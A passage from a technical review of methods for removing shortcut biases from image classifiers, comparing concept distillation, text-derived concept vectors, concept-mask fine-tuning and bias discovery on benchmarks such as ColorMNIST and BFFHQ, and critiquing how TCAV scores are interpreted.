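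Part of the teacher's benefit may therefore come from turning a filter CAV into something closer to a pattern CAV. This would also explain why larger mapping networks did worse, since copying the student's activations more closely reintroduces the noise. But this explanation is deduced from formulas for an idealised case, whereas the real encoder is convolutional, is trained only briefly and must also produce output that the decoder can use. Comparing concept distillation with a pattern CAV from the student alone would test the explanation, but the published experiments use logistic regression throughout.

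The best size for the mapping network is the one that gives the most accurate student on bias-conflicting samples, even if another size has a lower loss. An engineer therefore needs some of these samples for validation.

### Results on biased digits

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on ColorMNIST and two other biased versions of MNIST. In DecoyMNIST, a grey patch near the edge of the image indicates the digit. In TextureMNIST, which they introduced, each digit has its own texture in the training set, and textures are random in the test set.

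They compared it with three methods that penalise a network for relying on the wrong pixels:

- Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), which Dreyer and colleagues also tested, penalises the gradient at those pixels.
- Expected gradients (EG) penalises an importance score for each pixel, computed by averaging gradients over many reference points.
- Contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), from Rieger and colleagues, splits each logit into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and everything else, and penalises the first part.

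All three need a rule for which pixels to penalise. For ColorMNIST, the rule is that no single pixel should matter. The figures are test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | ColorMNIST | DecoyMNIST | TextureMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.1 | 52.84 | 11.23 |
| RRR | 0.1 | 99.0 | 11.35 |
| EG | 10.0 | 97.8 | 10.43 |
| CDEP | 31.0 | 97.2 | 10.18 |
| Concept loss without a teacher | 26.97 | 87.49 | 38.72 |
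| Concept distillation | 41.83 | 98.58 | 48.82 |
| Concept distillation with a pixel-level loss | 50.93 | 98.98 | 56.57 |

On ColorMNIST, concept distillation beat CDEP by almost 11 points, and adding RRR's loss raised accuracy by another nine. RRR did not improve accuracy on its own, but adding its loss helped more than adding the CDEP or EG loss, which Gupta and colleagues also tried. Most of the competing methods' scores on ColorMNIST and DecoyMNIST appear to come from a paper by Rieger and colleagues. They found that EG scored 10%, no better than guessing, only when its penalty was so strong that the network gave every image the same label.

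These are large relative gains from a very low base. An ordinary network trained on grey digits labels about 99% of them correctly, so even the best corrected network mislabels half the digits that it could in principle recognise.

DecoyMNIST shows no clear advantage for concept distillation. The competing methods all exceed 97% accuracy, because the grey patch occupies its own pixels and is easy for a rule to pick out. The teacher still matters, since the concept loss reached only 87.49% without one.

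The large lead on TextureMNIST is hard to interpret because the competing methods used the single-pixel rule designed for colour. Some of the other networks may also have stopped distinguishing digits at all. Of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, 1,135 are ones, so a network that labels every image "one" scores 11.35%, which is exactly RRR's score. In a further test with four kinds of recoloured or retextured digits, the uncorrected network scored 11.35% on every kind and CDEP scored 10.18% on every kind. If these networks relied on texture, their scores would probably vary from one kind to another.

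### How much the teacher contributes

A separate table of components lists 50.93% for the teacher and prototypes together, but this figure appears to include the pixel-level loss. The teacher alone scored 30.94% and prototypes alone 26.97%.

If the combined result is 41.83%, both gains are smaller but still substantial: adding the teacher to prototypes gains about 15 points instead of 24, and adding prototypes to the teacher gains 11 instead of 20. With neither, accuracy was 9.96%, no better than random guessing. Penalising the student's own filter CAV through the final loss stopped the network from following the reversed colours, but didn't teach it to recognise shape.

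The student also did better with a larger teacher. It reached 50.93% on ColorMNIST with the larger version of DINO and 39% with a smaller version, which has 21 million parameters. Both results presumably used the pixel-level loss.

### Test digits with other colours and textures

A network that no longer used colour would classify digits equally well whatever their colour. Gupta and colleagues tested the corrected networks, all trained with the pixel-level loss, on four sets of digits. In one set, which they call "pixel-hard", every pixel of a digit has its own random colour.

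| Test digits | Uncorrected, trained on ColorMNIST | CDEP, trained on ColorMNIST | Distillation, trained on ColorMNIST | Distillation, trained on TextureMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed colours | 0.00% | 23.38% | 50.93% | 45.36% |
| Random colours | 16.63% | 37.40% | 46.62% | 64.96% |
| Random textures | 15.76% | 28.66% | 32.30% | 56.57% |
| Random colour for each pixel | 15.87% | 33.11% | 38.88% | 61.29% |

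Among the networks trained on ColorMNIST, the one trained with concept distillation is the most accurate on every set, but its lead varies widely. It beats CDEP by 28 points on reversed colours, 9 on random colours and only 4 on random textures. The researchers also used accuracy on ColorMNIST to make several design choices, including the teacher, the number of concept images and the number of prototype clusters. If they used the reversed test digits for these choices, the 28-point lead is somewhat inflated, and the other three rows are a better comparison of the methods.

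CDEP's score on reversed colours is 23.38% here but 31.0% in the main comparison, although the two tests are supposed to be the same. Rieger and colleagues reported 31.0% with a spread of 2.3 points over thirty runs, so ordinary variation probably doesn't explain the gap. The lower figure may come from a new run with different settings. With the published figure, the lead over CDEP on reversed colours shrinks to 20 points, and the other three leads might shrink too.

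The network trained and corrected on textures did better on random colours than either network corrected for colour. Gupta and colleagues suggest this is because textures contain colour information, so removing a response to texture also removes some of the response to colour. The training set may also be a reason, since digits filled with patterns vary much more in colour than digits in one flat shade.

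They also compared the method with ClArC on a version of ColorMNIST with 20% bias, taking ClArC's results from its original paper because its code wasn't publicly available. ClArC's accuracy varied more from digit to digit, which they attribute to its use of a separate CAV for each class.

### Results on faces

BFFHQ is the only dataset of real photographs on which Gupta and colleagues corrected a classifier. They trained the student to recognise gender and tested it on the bias-conflicting samples, old women and young men. Random guessing between the two classes would give 50% accuracy.

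They chose two methods for comparison that learn from bias-conflicting samples or from labels for the unwanted feature. EnD uses those labels to penalise a network for encoding the feature. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced DFA, which trains one encoder for the features that define a class and another for the features that merely accompany it. DFA then swaps the accompanying features between images to create artificial bias-conflicting samples.

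| Method | Accuracy on old women and young men |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 56.87% |
| EnD | 56.87% |
| DFA, as Gupta and colleagues list it | 61.27% |
| DFA, full method | 63.87% |
| Concept loss without a teacher | 59.4% |
| Concept distillation | 63% |

Gupta and colleagues fairly describe their 63% as comparable with the rivals, but one problem with the comparison is that 61.27% isn't DFA's best result. Lee and colleagues reported that figure, with the same spread of 3.26 points, for a reduced version that swaps features from the start of training. The two encoders haven't yet separated the two kinds of feature at that stage, so the swaps mostly add noise. The full method waits 10,000 training steps before swapping and reached 63.87%, slightly more than concept distillation.

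The second problem is that Lee and colleagues used BFFHQ the other way round, with networks that recognised age and gender as the unwanted feature. Yet their scores for the uncorrected network and for EnD match those in Gupta and colleagues' later paper to two decimal places, including the spreads, so the later paper probably reused them. If so, the apparent gain of six points over the uncorrected network comes from comparing results on two different tasks. The most reliable comparison is between the two versions of the concept loss, where adding the teacher raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

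A later method needs neither concept sets nor labels for the unwanted feature. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) train an image generator on the biased dataset, use the generated images to train a deliberately biased network, and treat the real images that this network misclassifies as likely bias-conflicting samples. They report beating the best earlier results on four benchmark datasets.

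### An application outside classification

Gupta and colleagues also applied the concept loss to intrinsic image decomposition, which splits a photograph into the colours of its surfaces and the light falling on them. They used scenes with varying materials or varying light as concept sets, so that each output would respond only to the property it represents. Training the surface-colour branch alone lowered its mean squared error from 0.066 to 0.052 and left the error for light at 0.027. Without the concept loss, extra training increased both errors. The method can therefore be useful beyond removing shortcuts, although this experiment tested only one base network and didn't use prototypes.

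### What the student inherits from its teacher

If the teacher has learned the same shortcut as the student, it can't supply a clean vector. To measure this, Gupta and colleagues replaced DINO with a small teacher that had the same architecture as the student. They trained it on versions of ColorMNIST in which different shares of the digits had their usual colour, then used it to correct a student trained on fully biased digits.

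| Teacher | Student's accuracy on reversed colours |
|---|---|
| 5% of digits in their usual colour | 40.47% |
| 10% | 33.18% |
| 25% | 30.38% |
| 75% | 28.74% |
| 90% | 23.23% |
| 100% | 23.63% |
| Trained only on grey digits | 23.6% |
| No teacher | 26.97% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that distillation helps even when the teacher is highly biased, but their results support this only weakly. A teacher with 75% bias improves the student by less than two points over having no teacher, and at 90% or more the student does worse than with its own vector. They attribute the loss at 100% to errors in the mapping. The student's performance falls most steeply between 5% and 10% bias, but they don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

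The 5% result is almost as good as DINO's 41.83%, which shows that a teacher needn't be large. Training data in which colour and digit vary nearly independently can be enough. But an engineer with thousands of digits in mixed colours could train the classifier on them directly. A large pretrained teacher is useful because it has learned from varied images that the engineer doesn't have.

The grey-trained teacher had no colour shortcut, but it failed because it had never processed colour, so its activations represented the concept poorly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the teacher must already represent the concept for distillation to work well. The accuracy filter may not detect this failure, because a teacher that ignores colour can still separate the coloured patches from the white blobs by shape or brightness. A better check is whether the teacher can distinguish red patches from green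 ones of the same shape and brightness.

DINO is a good teacher for ColorMNIST because its training images did not contain the artificial link between digits and colours. Age and gender are harder because a teacher trained on ordinary photographs may have learned some of the same associations as the student, such as between age and clothing or gender and hair length. The vector for "old" would then carry these associations into the student, even if the concept images were carefully chosen. The BFFHQ experiment used only DINO, so it doesn't show how much a biased teacher harms a face classifier.

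*Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) describes a related approach in which the student learns to match the teacher's explanations of its predictions instead of a concept vector. This approach also requires a teacher that can classify the training images without being influenced by their spurious correlations. If no such teacher exists, the paper proposes training one on cleaned images, in which random noise replaces the biased backgrounds. During distillation, the teacher receives the cleaned version of each image and the student receives the original. Cleaning requires masks that separate objects from backgrounds, so it is better suited to shortcuts that occupy their own region of the image than to shortcuts such as colour or age.

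An engineer with a reliable teacher could also use it as the classifier by training a small output layer on its activations. This avoids the mapping but makes the classifier much larger, and the output layer could still learn the shortcut from the biased labels. Gupta and colleagues don't test this alternative, so it is unclear how much of the teacher's advantage a small student keeps.

### Replication and later work

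Most of the evidence for concept distillation comes from small students and from digits with artificial shortcuts, so it is of little use for predicting accuracy on photographs. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which looks for biased concepts without labels, puts its coloured-digit results in an appendix because such simple, artificial data work better as a controlled toy setting than as a main benchmark. Its main results use photographs of birds and celebrity faces.

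Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the full method. Replicating the digit experiments should be feasible, since Gupta and colleagues have released their code, concept sets and scripts for creating the MNIST versions. The most useful additions to those experiments would be a pattern CAV from the student and several runs for each teacher.

Later work has used concept penalties without a separate teacher. In *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe extract concepts from the network itself, ask people which ones it should or shouldn't rely on, and add a corresponding penalty when they retrain it. This avoids the mapping and the teacher's biases, but the concepts again come from the biased network, which may not represent the shortcut separately from the class.

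## Correcting a model without hand-collected concept images

Most of the corrections described so far start from images that somebody chose to define a concept. Collecting them can take a specialist's time, and nobody collects images for a shortcut they don't suspect. Other methods get concepts from clusters of image pieces, from text, or from the network's own mistakes. They avoid most of the collecting, but people then have to work out what the concepts mean and decide which ones the classifier shouldn't use.

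### Clustering pieces of images

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, builds concept sets from a class's own photographs:

1. Take about 50 images of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The pieces then range from patches of texture to whole objects.
2. Enlarge every piece to the network's input size and record its activation in a late layer.
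3. Group pieces with similar activations by K-means, and discard those far from their cluster's centre.
4. Treat each cluster as a concept set and compute its TCAV score for the class.

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They then found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked for that class.

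People find the clusters coherent but agree less on what they mean. About 30 participants tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts from Broden. When participants described a cluster in one word, only 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", a difference that matters to an engineer who wants to remove the concept.

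Like heatmaps, ACE can't separate properties that share the same pixels, so clustering pieces of red zeros gives no concept set for "red" alone.

### Concept directions from text

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. CLIP's vector for the word "striped" can therefore replace a set of striped images. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) extends this to other vision models by training one linear layer to map their activations into CLIP's space.

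Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024), in *TextCAVs*, map in the other direction to obtain a CAV for the classifier itself. If Ψ(*c*) is CLIP's vector for the text *c*, and *h* is a linear map from CLIP's space to the classifier's activation space, the CAV is

*v* = *h*(Ψ(*c*))

To train *h*, they run unlabelled images through both CLIP and the classifier and minimise the squared difference between the mapped CLIP vectors and the classifier's activations. The classifier can't process text, so they also train a reverse map *g* and penalise any difference between a text vector Ψ(*c*) and *g*(*h*(Ψ(*c*))), the result of mapping it to the classifier's activation space and back. Once both maps are trained, testing a new concept requires only a typed phrase. They use the layer just before the output, where the gradient is the same for every image, so the sensitivity test needs no images.

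They tested the method on a planted shortcut in chest X-rays. They removed from the training set every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, so every remaining patient with a collapsed lung also had a device. They ranked 5,000 sentences from radiology reports by how strongly each raised the biased network's logit for "collapsed lung". Of the top 50 sentences, 44 referred to support devices, compared with 13 for a network trained on the full data. Only 4% of the biased network's top sentences described the disease itself, compared with 56% for the other network.

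The unmanipulated network's 13 sentences about devices are harder to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues write that unexpected sentences may appear because the network really uses those features, the mapping is inaccurate, or the gradient is noisy. A difference between two networks' lists is therefore stronger evidence than one list alone, but an engineer usually has no clean network for comparison.

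CLIP's text vectors also occupy a different region of its space from its image vectors, a gap that *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes. Suppose that every text vector is the sum of a part *m* common to all texts and a part *d* specific to the concept. The sensitivity is then

∇*z* · *h*(*m*) + ∇*z* · *h*(*d*)

The first term is the same for every concept, so it doesn't affect their ranking. But it can change the sign of the sensitivity, and therefore the TCAV score, which counts signs. Subtracting the vector for "young person" from the one for "old person" cancels *m*, much as a relative CAV cancels what two image sets share. Instead of mapping the text, *LG-CAV* (2024) trains a CAV to reproduce the scores that a vision-language model gives a set of images for the concept. It then uses such vectors to correct classifiers.

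Automatic labels can also reduce the confusion between concepts that occur together. In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) have a multimodal language model label every image for 256 concepts, then regress the activations on all the labels at once, whereas a pattern CAV uses a single label. In the earlier example, where more old people than young people wore glasses, a label for glasses would let the regression separate the effect of glasses from that of age. On photographs of everyday objects, this method reduced the typical cosine similarity between concept vectors from 0.171 to 0.111. Zhou and Gerych note that the labels may contain the labelling model's errors and that the regression can't account for concepts missing from the list. They tested the vectors on retrieving images, not on correcting a classifier.

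### Fine-tuning on machine-drawn concept masks

Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use concepts to tell a classifier where to look. Their method needs no CAV and has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, lists visual attributes for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird.
2. GroundedSAM, a model that outlines whatever a phrase describes, looks for each attribute in 30 images of the class. The method drops attributes that it finds in 15% of the images or fewer. This left 1,852 concepts for 500 ImageNet classes, fewer than four per class.
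3. For each training image, GroundedSAM outlines all the class's remaining concepts, and the method merges the outlines into one mask.
4. Fine-tuning aligns the classifier's relevance map with the mask. The map is a heatmap with a value Φ between 0 and 1 for each patch of the image.

The alignment loss has a term for the patches inside the mask, *S*, and one for those outside it, *S̄*:

*L*_align = −(0.5/|*S*|) Σ_{*p* in *S*} log Φ_*p* − (1.2/|*S̄*|) Σ_{*p* in *S̄*} log(1 − Φ_*p*)

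A background patch with relevance 0.9 contributes −log(0.1) ≈ 2.3 to the second sum, while one with relevance 0.1 contributes about 0.1. The total loss is 0.8 times the alignment loss plus 0.2 times a classification loss. The classification loss uses the network's own predictions as labels, which keeps the network from losing accuracy as its heatmaps improve.

Fine-tuning used 1,500 images, three from each of the 500 classes. Nobody annotated them, although checking the concepts required running GroundedSAM on another 30 images per class, or 15,000 in all.

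Elisha and colleagues compared the method with four others that act on a network's explanations. RRR and GradMask penalise gradients outside the object. RRDA uses explanations to alter the training images, and RobustViT aligns the relevance map with a mask of the whole object. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-B, a vision transformer. SI-Score consists of artificial images that vary an object's location, rotation or size. RobustViT's figures are for human-drawn masks.

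| Test images | Original | GradMask | RRR | RRDA | RobustViT | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 80.41 | 80.65 | 80.89 | 81.12 | 80.24 | 81.35 |
| SI-Score, location | 34.26 | 35.18 | 36.42 | 38.54 | 39.02 | 39.15 |
| SI-Score, rotation | 40.26 | 42.15 | 44.83 | 50.73 | 51.69 | 52.15 |
| SI-Score, size | 55.26 | 57.45 | 59.14 | 62.72 | 62.49 | 63.15 |

Concept masks gave the highest accuracy in every row. On SI-Score, they beat the original network by 5 to 12 points but the next-best method by less than half a point. Their practical advantage over RobustViT is that nobody has to draw masks.

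The gains on real photographs are harder to establish because the published figures disagree. ImageNet-A contains photographs that standard networks get wrong, ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings, and ImageNet-R contains art and cartoons. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports much larger gains for ViT-B in its main results than in a later comparison of concept masks with human-drawn object masks.

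| Test images | Main results, before | Main results, after | Comparison, before | Comparison, object masks | Comparison, concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 13.26 | 27.76 | 16.09 | 24.12 | 26.05 |
| ObjectNet | 33.26 | 54.28 | 35.12 | 41.70 | 42.29 |
| ImageNet-R | 30.26 | 48.47 | 33.81 | 35.95 | 36.69 |

The main results average five random choices of classes that differ by less than one point, so the choice of classes can't explain a 15-point gap on ImageNet-R. In those results, four quite different networks also score between 48.33% and 48.53% on ImageNet-R, although their accuracies on ordinary ImageNet photos range from 81% to 87%. The smaller gains are the safer estimate. They agree better with a test on the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning, where the four networks gained an average of 8.0 points on ImageNet-A, 6.5 on ObjectNet and 2.5 on ImageNet-R. That test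 also shows that the networks learned something more general than where to look for particular objects.

Most of the improvement seems to come from ignoring the background. Object masks alone achieved at least 74% of the gain in each row of the comparison, but they lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about a point, whereas concept masks raised it by about a point. When Elisha and colleagues removed the term that rewards relevance inside the mask, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A hardly changed (24.11% to 24.10%). When they removed the term that penalises relevance outside the mask, accuracy fell to 19.14%.

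The method is therefore suited to shortcuts outside the object. It would not correct a model's reliance on a digit's colour or a face's age, because the mask includes those features. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* lists further weaknesses, including attributes that cannot be outlined, such as "aggressive behaviour" for a lion, and parts that fill less than 2% of the image. It also lists specialised fields such as medicine, where the language model's vocabulary may be imprecise or incomplete.

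### Finding bias concepts in the network's mistakes

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, from the University of Hamburg, describes a method that doesn't use a language model to decide which concepts matter. The method needs a trained network and an audit set of held-out images with ordinary class labels. For each class, it cuts patches from the images that the network assigns to that class and factorises the patches' activations into a few concept vectors with no negative entries. Each activation is then approximately a weighted sum of these vectors, with non-negative weights.

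The network's errors show which concepts are suspicious. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of the training birds have the matching background. Suppose the network mistakes a land bird over water for a waterbird. The image already shows a land bird's body, so what the network lacks for the right answer is probably vegetation. The method takes a gradient step on the activation that lowers the loss,

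*a*′ = *a* − *d*∇*L*(*a*)

and records which concepts appear or disappear. Vegetation should appear when the step corrects a missed land bird, and disappear when it corrects a waterbird that the network mistook for a land bird.

The bias score is the average of two rates. If a concept appears in 80% of the first kind of error and disappears in 60% of the second, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction, its score is 0.7. The researchers suppress every concept that scores above 0.55 by subtracting its contribution from the activation and rescaling the result to the activation's original length. They do this each time the network processes an image, so the weights stay the same.

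The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. As a control, the researchers suppressed the same number of random concepts. In this version of ColorMNIST, 95% of the training digits have their usual colour. The researchers tried three audit sets.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Bias concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9 | 63.8 | 43.7 |
| CelebA, blond hair | 43.4 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
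| ColorMNIST, audit set with the same colour bias | 31.2 | 23.0 | 11.1 |
| ColorMNIST, audit set without colour bias | 31.2 | 15.0 | 4.6 |
| ColorMNIST, audit set with a different colour bias | 31.2 | 30.4 | 19.1 |

The Waterbirds result is strong for a method that uses no bias labels or retraining, and overall accuracy also rose from 82.1% to 86.4%. The comparison on CelebA, where the shortcut was gender, is weaker because the control varied by 17.9 points between runs. Methods that retrain with group labels do much better, reaching 87 to 93% on Waterbirds and 81 to 89% on CelebA, although the Waterbirds figures come from a larger network.

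On ColorMNIST, suppression lowered worst group accuracy with all three audit sets, even though the method had found the colours. The researchers suggest that the network's representations of colour and digit shape overlap, so removing one damages the other. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* also applies the method to networks trained on digits with random colours, where there was no colour shortcut to remove. One or two concepts per network still exceeded the threshold on average, and suppressing them lowered worst group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the audit set. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a concept before deciding whether to suppress it.

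The only work left for a person is to look at the patches that activate each concept most, which the method displays. An image-labelling model suggests names for the concepts. For Waterbirds, the names included "bamboo" and "wave", which clearly describe backgrounds. For CelebA, they included hair, lips and eye make-up, and none of the concepts correlated strongly with gender. Gender is spread over the whole face, so each patch captures only part of it.

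The method also depends on the network making errors on the audit set. In the fully biased ColorMNIST of the earlier sections, a network could classify every digit in a similarly biased audit set correctly, which would leave nothing to score. An engineer would first have to find images that break the link between color and digit, which is part of the work the method is supposed to save.

### What leaks through named concepts

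A concept bottleneck model might be a simpler solution, because it predicts the label only from an image's scores for named concepts. If no concept mentions gender, the label might not depend on it. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of people engaged in 200 activities. GPT-3 proposed the concepts, of which 1,976 remained after the first round of filtering, and CLIP scored the images for them.

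They measured bias amplification by comparing how well a person's gender can be guessed from the model's predicted activity labels and from the true labels. They first added random errors to the true labels until these were only as accurate as the predictions. If gender is easier to guess from the predictions, the model has strengthened the link between gender and activity.

The bottleneck barely reduced bias amplification, which was 8.19%, compared with 8.68% for an ordinary classifier trained on the same CLIP features. Most of the concepts had nothing to do with gender, but their scores still carried information about it. When the researchers trained the model to predict gender instead of activity, it gave high weights to "necktie" and "blouse", but also to "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". CLIP gives almost every concept a score somewhat above zero, and the pattern across hundreds of small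 scores works like an ordinary hidden layer. For one photograph of frying, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the largest eight, and without them the model predicted "cooking".

Tong and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A top-*k* filter** keeps only an image's *k* highest concept scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no gender labels.
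- **Removing biased concepts** deletes those that best predict gender, or those that a language model rates as most biased.
- **Adversarial debiasing** applies the adversarial training described earlier to the model's output, with gender in place of race. It needs gender labels.

Removing concepts was the least effective method. When the researchers deleted concepts and retrained the model, bias did not fall, because the model used other concepts to carry the same information. Setting the concepts' scores to zero without retraining reduced bias amplification by 0.5 percentage points for the 50 concepts that best predicted gender, and by 0.3 points for the 46 that the language model picked. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 points in both cases.

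The other two remedies worked better, especially together:

| Model | Accuracy | Bias amplification | Accuracy after adversarial debiasing | Bias amplification after adversarial debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 30.74% | 7.12% | – | – |
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP features | 44.10% | 8.68% | 42.83% | 7.21% |
| Concept bottleneck | 41.51% | 8.19% | 40.06% | 6.87% |
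| Concept bottleneck with top-*k* filter | 43.35% | 7.84% | 42.69% | 6.29% |

The best combination lowered bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary classifier, but most of the bias remained, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. CLIP alone had a bias amplification of 7.12% before any training on these photographs, so much of the bias probably comes from CLIP, which supplies the concept scores. A biased teacher passes its associations on to a student in the same way in concept distillation.

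### Who decides which concepts are illegitimate

Automatic methods can propose concepts, but whether a classifier should use them depends on the task. Elisha and colleagues count "water" as useful evidence for "duck", and a mask that includes the water rewards the network for relying on it. The Hamburg researchers treat water behind a waterbird as the bias to remove. Both choices are reasonable, because a wildlife survey may benefit from the background, while a classifier that has to recognise birds in unfamiliar places shouldn't depend on it.

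Concepts about people are harder to judge. Tong and colleagues consider neckties and blouses clear proxies for gender, but "nurse", "football" and "receptionist desk" are linked to gender and also help to recognise some activities. They asked a language model to rate the concepts because they thought checking all 1,976 by hand would take too many resources. But at ten seconds each, one person could read the list in about five and a half hours. The difficult cases would take longer, but those are where relying on a language model is least justified.

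Concepts missing from the list are a more serious problem than doubtful entries, because reviewers never see them. Language models suggest what usually belongs to a class, but many shortcuts, such as timestamps and hospital tags, don't belong to it. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) fix a list of 25 language-model concepts per class, use CLIP to locate them, and then find the directions that best reconstruct a frozen classifier's activations. This solves ACE's naming problem, and the named concepts explain predictions about as well as the best unnamed ones. But if the classifier relies on a timestamp and the list doesn't include one, the method has to attribute the timestamp's effect to other concepts or leave it out.

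Proposing concepts from the images themselves reduces this risk. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) train a vision-language model to describe what distinguishes each image from others. On medical images, its concepts revealed misleading visual cues and led to a more robust classifier. But the model can only describe differences it can detect and put into words, so it may miss a faint difference in brightness between two hospitals' scanners.

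A small hand-collected set is still useful for checking concepts that were found automatically. If ACE's results suggest that a network recognises basketball by the jerseys, an engineer can collect a few dozen photographs of jerseys away from any court and use the ordinary TCAV test to compare them with photographs of other shirts. This takes far less work than collecting images for every concept that might matter.

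## Judging whether the bias has been removed

Fine-tuning with a concept loss trains the classifier to lower that loss, so a lower value shows only that the training worked as intended. Testing whether the classifier still uses the concept requires measurements that the fine-tuning didn't optimise, made on images not used for training or tuning.

### What to measure

The first thing to check is accuracy in each group. The invented gender classifier from earlier labelled 97% of all images correctly, but only 20% of the old women and 30% of the young men. Suppose a correction raises both to 70% and lowers accuracy on young women and old men to 94%. Average group accuracy then rises from 61.75% to 82%, and worst group accuracy from 20% to 70%. But ordinary accuracy falls from 97% to 93.5%, because most of the images are of young women and old men. An engineer who looked only at ordinary accuracy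 would reject a good correction. For this reason, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) still uses worst group accuracy to evaluate its correction, even though the correction needs no group labels for training.

A worst-group accuracy of 70% can mean that the network still uses the shortcut or that the group is hard to classify. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares a suspect network with one trained on balanced groups, using the same balanced test set. The comparison works equally well for a corrected network. If the balanced network also reaches about 70% on that group, little of the error comes from the shortcut. But training the balanced network takes many bias-conflicting samples, which engineers often don't have.

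Accuracy on clean images shows whether the correction damaged something useful. If the bias comes from a watermark, the clean images are photographs without one. For ColorMNIST, they would be the original grey digits, although Gupta and colleagues tested their ColorMNIST networks only on coloured and textured digits. Every face has an age, so there are no clean images for age, and we have to use the accuracies of the large groups instead.

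The third measurement is sensitivity to the concept. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept, measured by the accuracy of the CAV's classifier, from whether it uses the concept, measured by sensitivity. A correction only needs to change whether the network uses the concept. If the early layers changed during fine-tuning, measuring sensitivity requires a new CAV, as explained earlier. If they stayed frozen, as in RR-ClArC, refitting the CAV on the same images gives the same vector, whose influence the training has already suppressed. A fair test then requires new concept images, a later layer, or both.

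Finally, the same bias can take other forms. The best ColorMNIST network of Gupta and colleagues still responded to colour, since it was more accurate on digits with reversed colours than on digits with random ones. This is odd because random colours sometimes match a digit's training colour, which should help a network that still partly relies on its old shortcut. The correction may have suited reversed colours in particular.

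The researchers also moved the colour from the digit to the background. Their network's heatmaps still highlighted the digit's shape, unlike those of a network corrected with CDEP, the rival method that penalises groups of pixels. They don't report accuracies for this test, which would have been stronger evidence than the heatmaps.

### Why a lower TCAV score proves little

Gupta and colleagues also report TCAV scores before and after correction, and treat the lower scores as evidence that their networks became less sensitive to the bias. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their figures, show how far each score is from the neutral value of 0.5.

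| Dataset | Concept | Score before | Score after | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST | Colour | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| DecoyMNIST | Grey patches | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| TextureMNIST | Textures | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| BFFHQ | Age | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Two of the four scores moved away from neutral. If the scores are taken at face value, age affected the face classifier more consistently after the correction than before it. The uncorrected ColorMNIST network got 0.1% of the reversed digits right, so it relied almost wholly on colour, yet its score was the closest to neutral.

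Both puzzles arise because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Consider three invented networks, each tested on ten images:

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Five of +4, five of −4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| One of +4, nine of −4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| One of +0.01, nine of −0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The first network depends heavily on the concept but has a neutral score. The uncorrected ColorMNIST network may be like this. Its concept set contained flat patches in many colours and its negative set contained white blobs, so the CAV represented "coloured" in general, while the network's predictions depended on the specific colour. A step towards "coloured" could easily raise the logit for some digits and lower it for others. Testing "red" on zeros alone would have been a much better test.

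The corrected face classifier's score of 0.13 isn't enough on its own to determine whether the correction has reversed the bias, as in the second network, or almost removed it, as in the third, where the few traces left happen to be negative. Any sensitivities of exactly zero would lower the score further.

The table's scores are also ambiguous because Gupta and colleagues define sensitivity by the gradient of the loss, whereas Kim and colleagues used the gradient of the logit. A concept that raises the loss makes the model less likely to predict the correct label, so if the table follows the loss definition, its high scores mean the opposite of what they usually do.

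Dreyer and colleagues measured both the score and the average size of the sensitivity, and their results include real examples of these patterns. RRR penalises gradients inside a pixel mask. The sizes are in the paper's own units, and the accuracies are for images with the artefact.

| Network and correction | TCAV score | Average size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamps, RRR | 1.00 → 0.08 | 4.35 → 2.07 | 52.9% → 59.1% |
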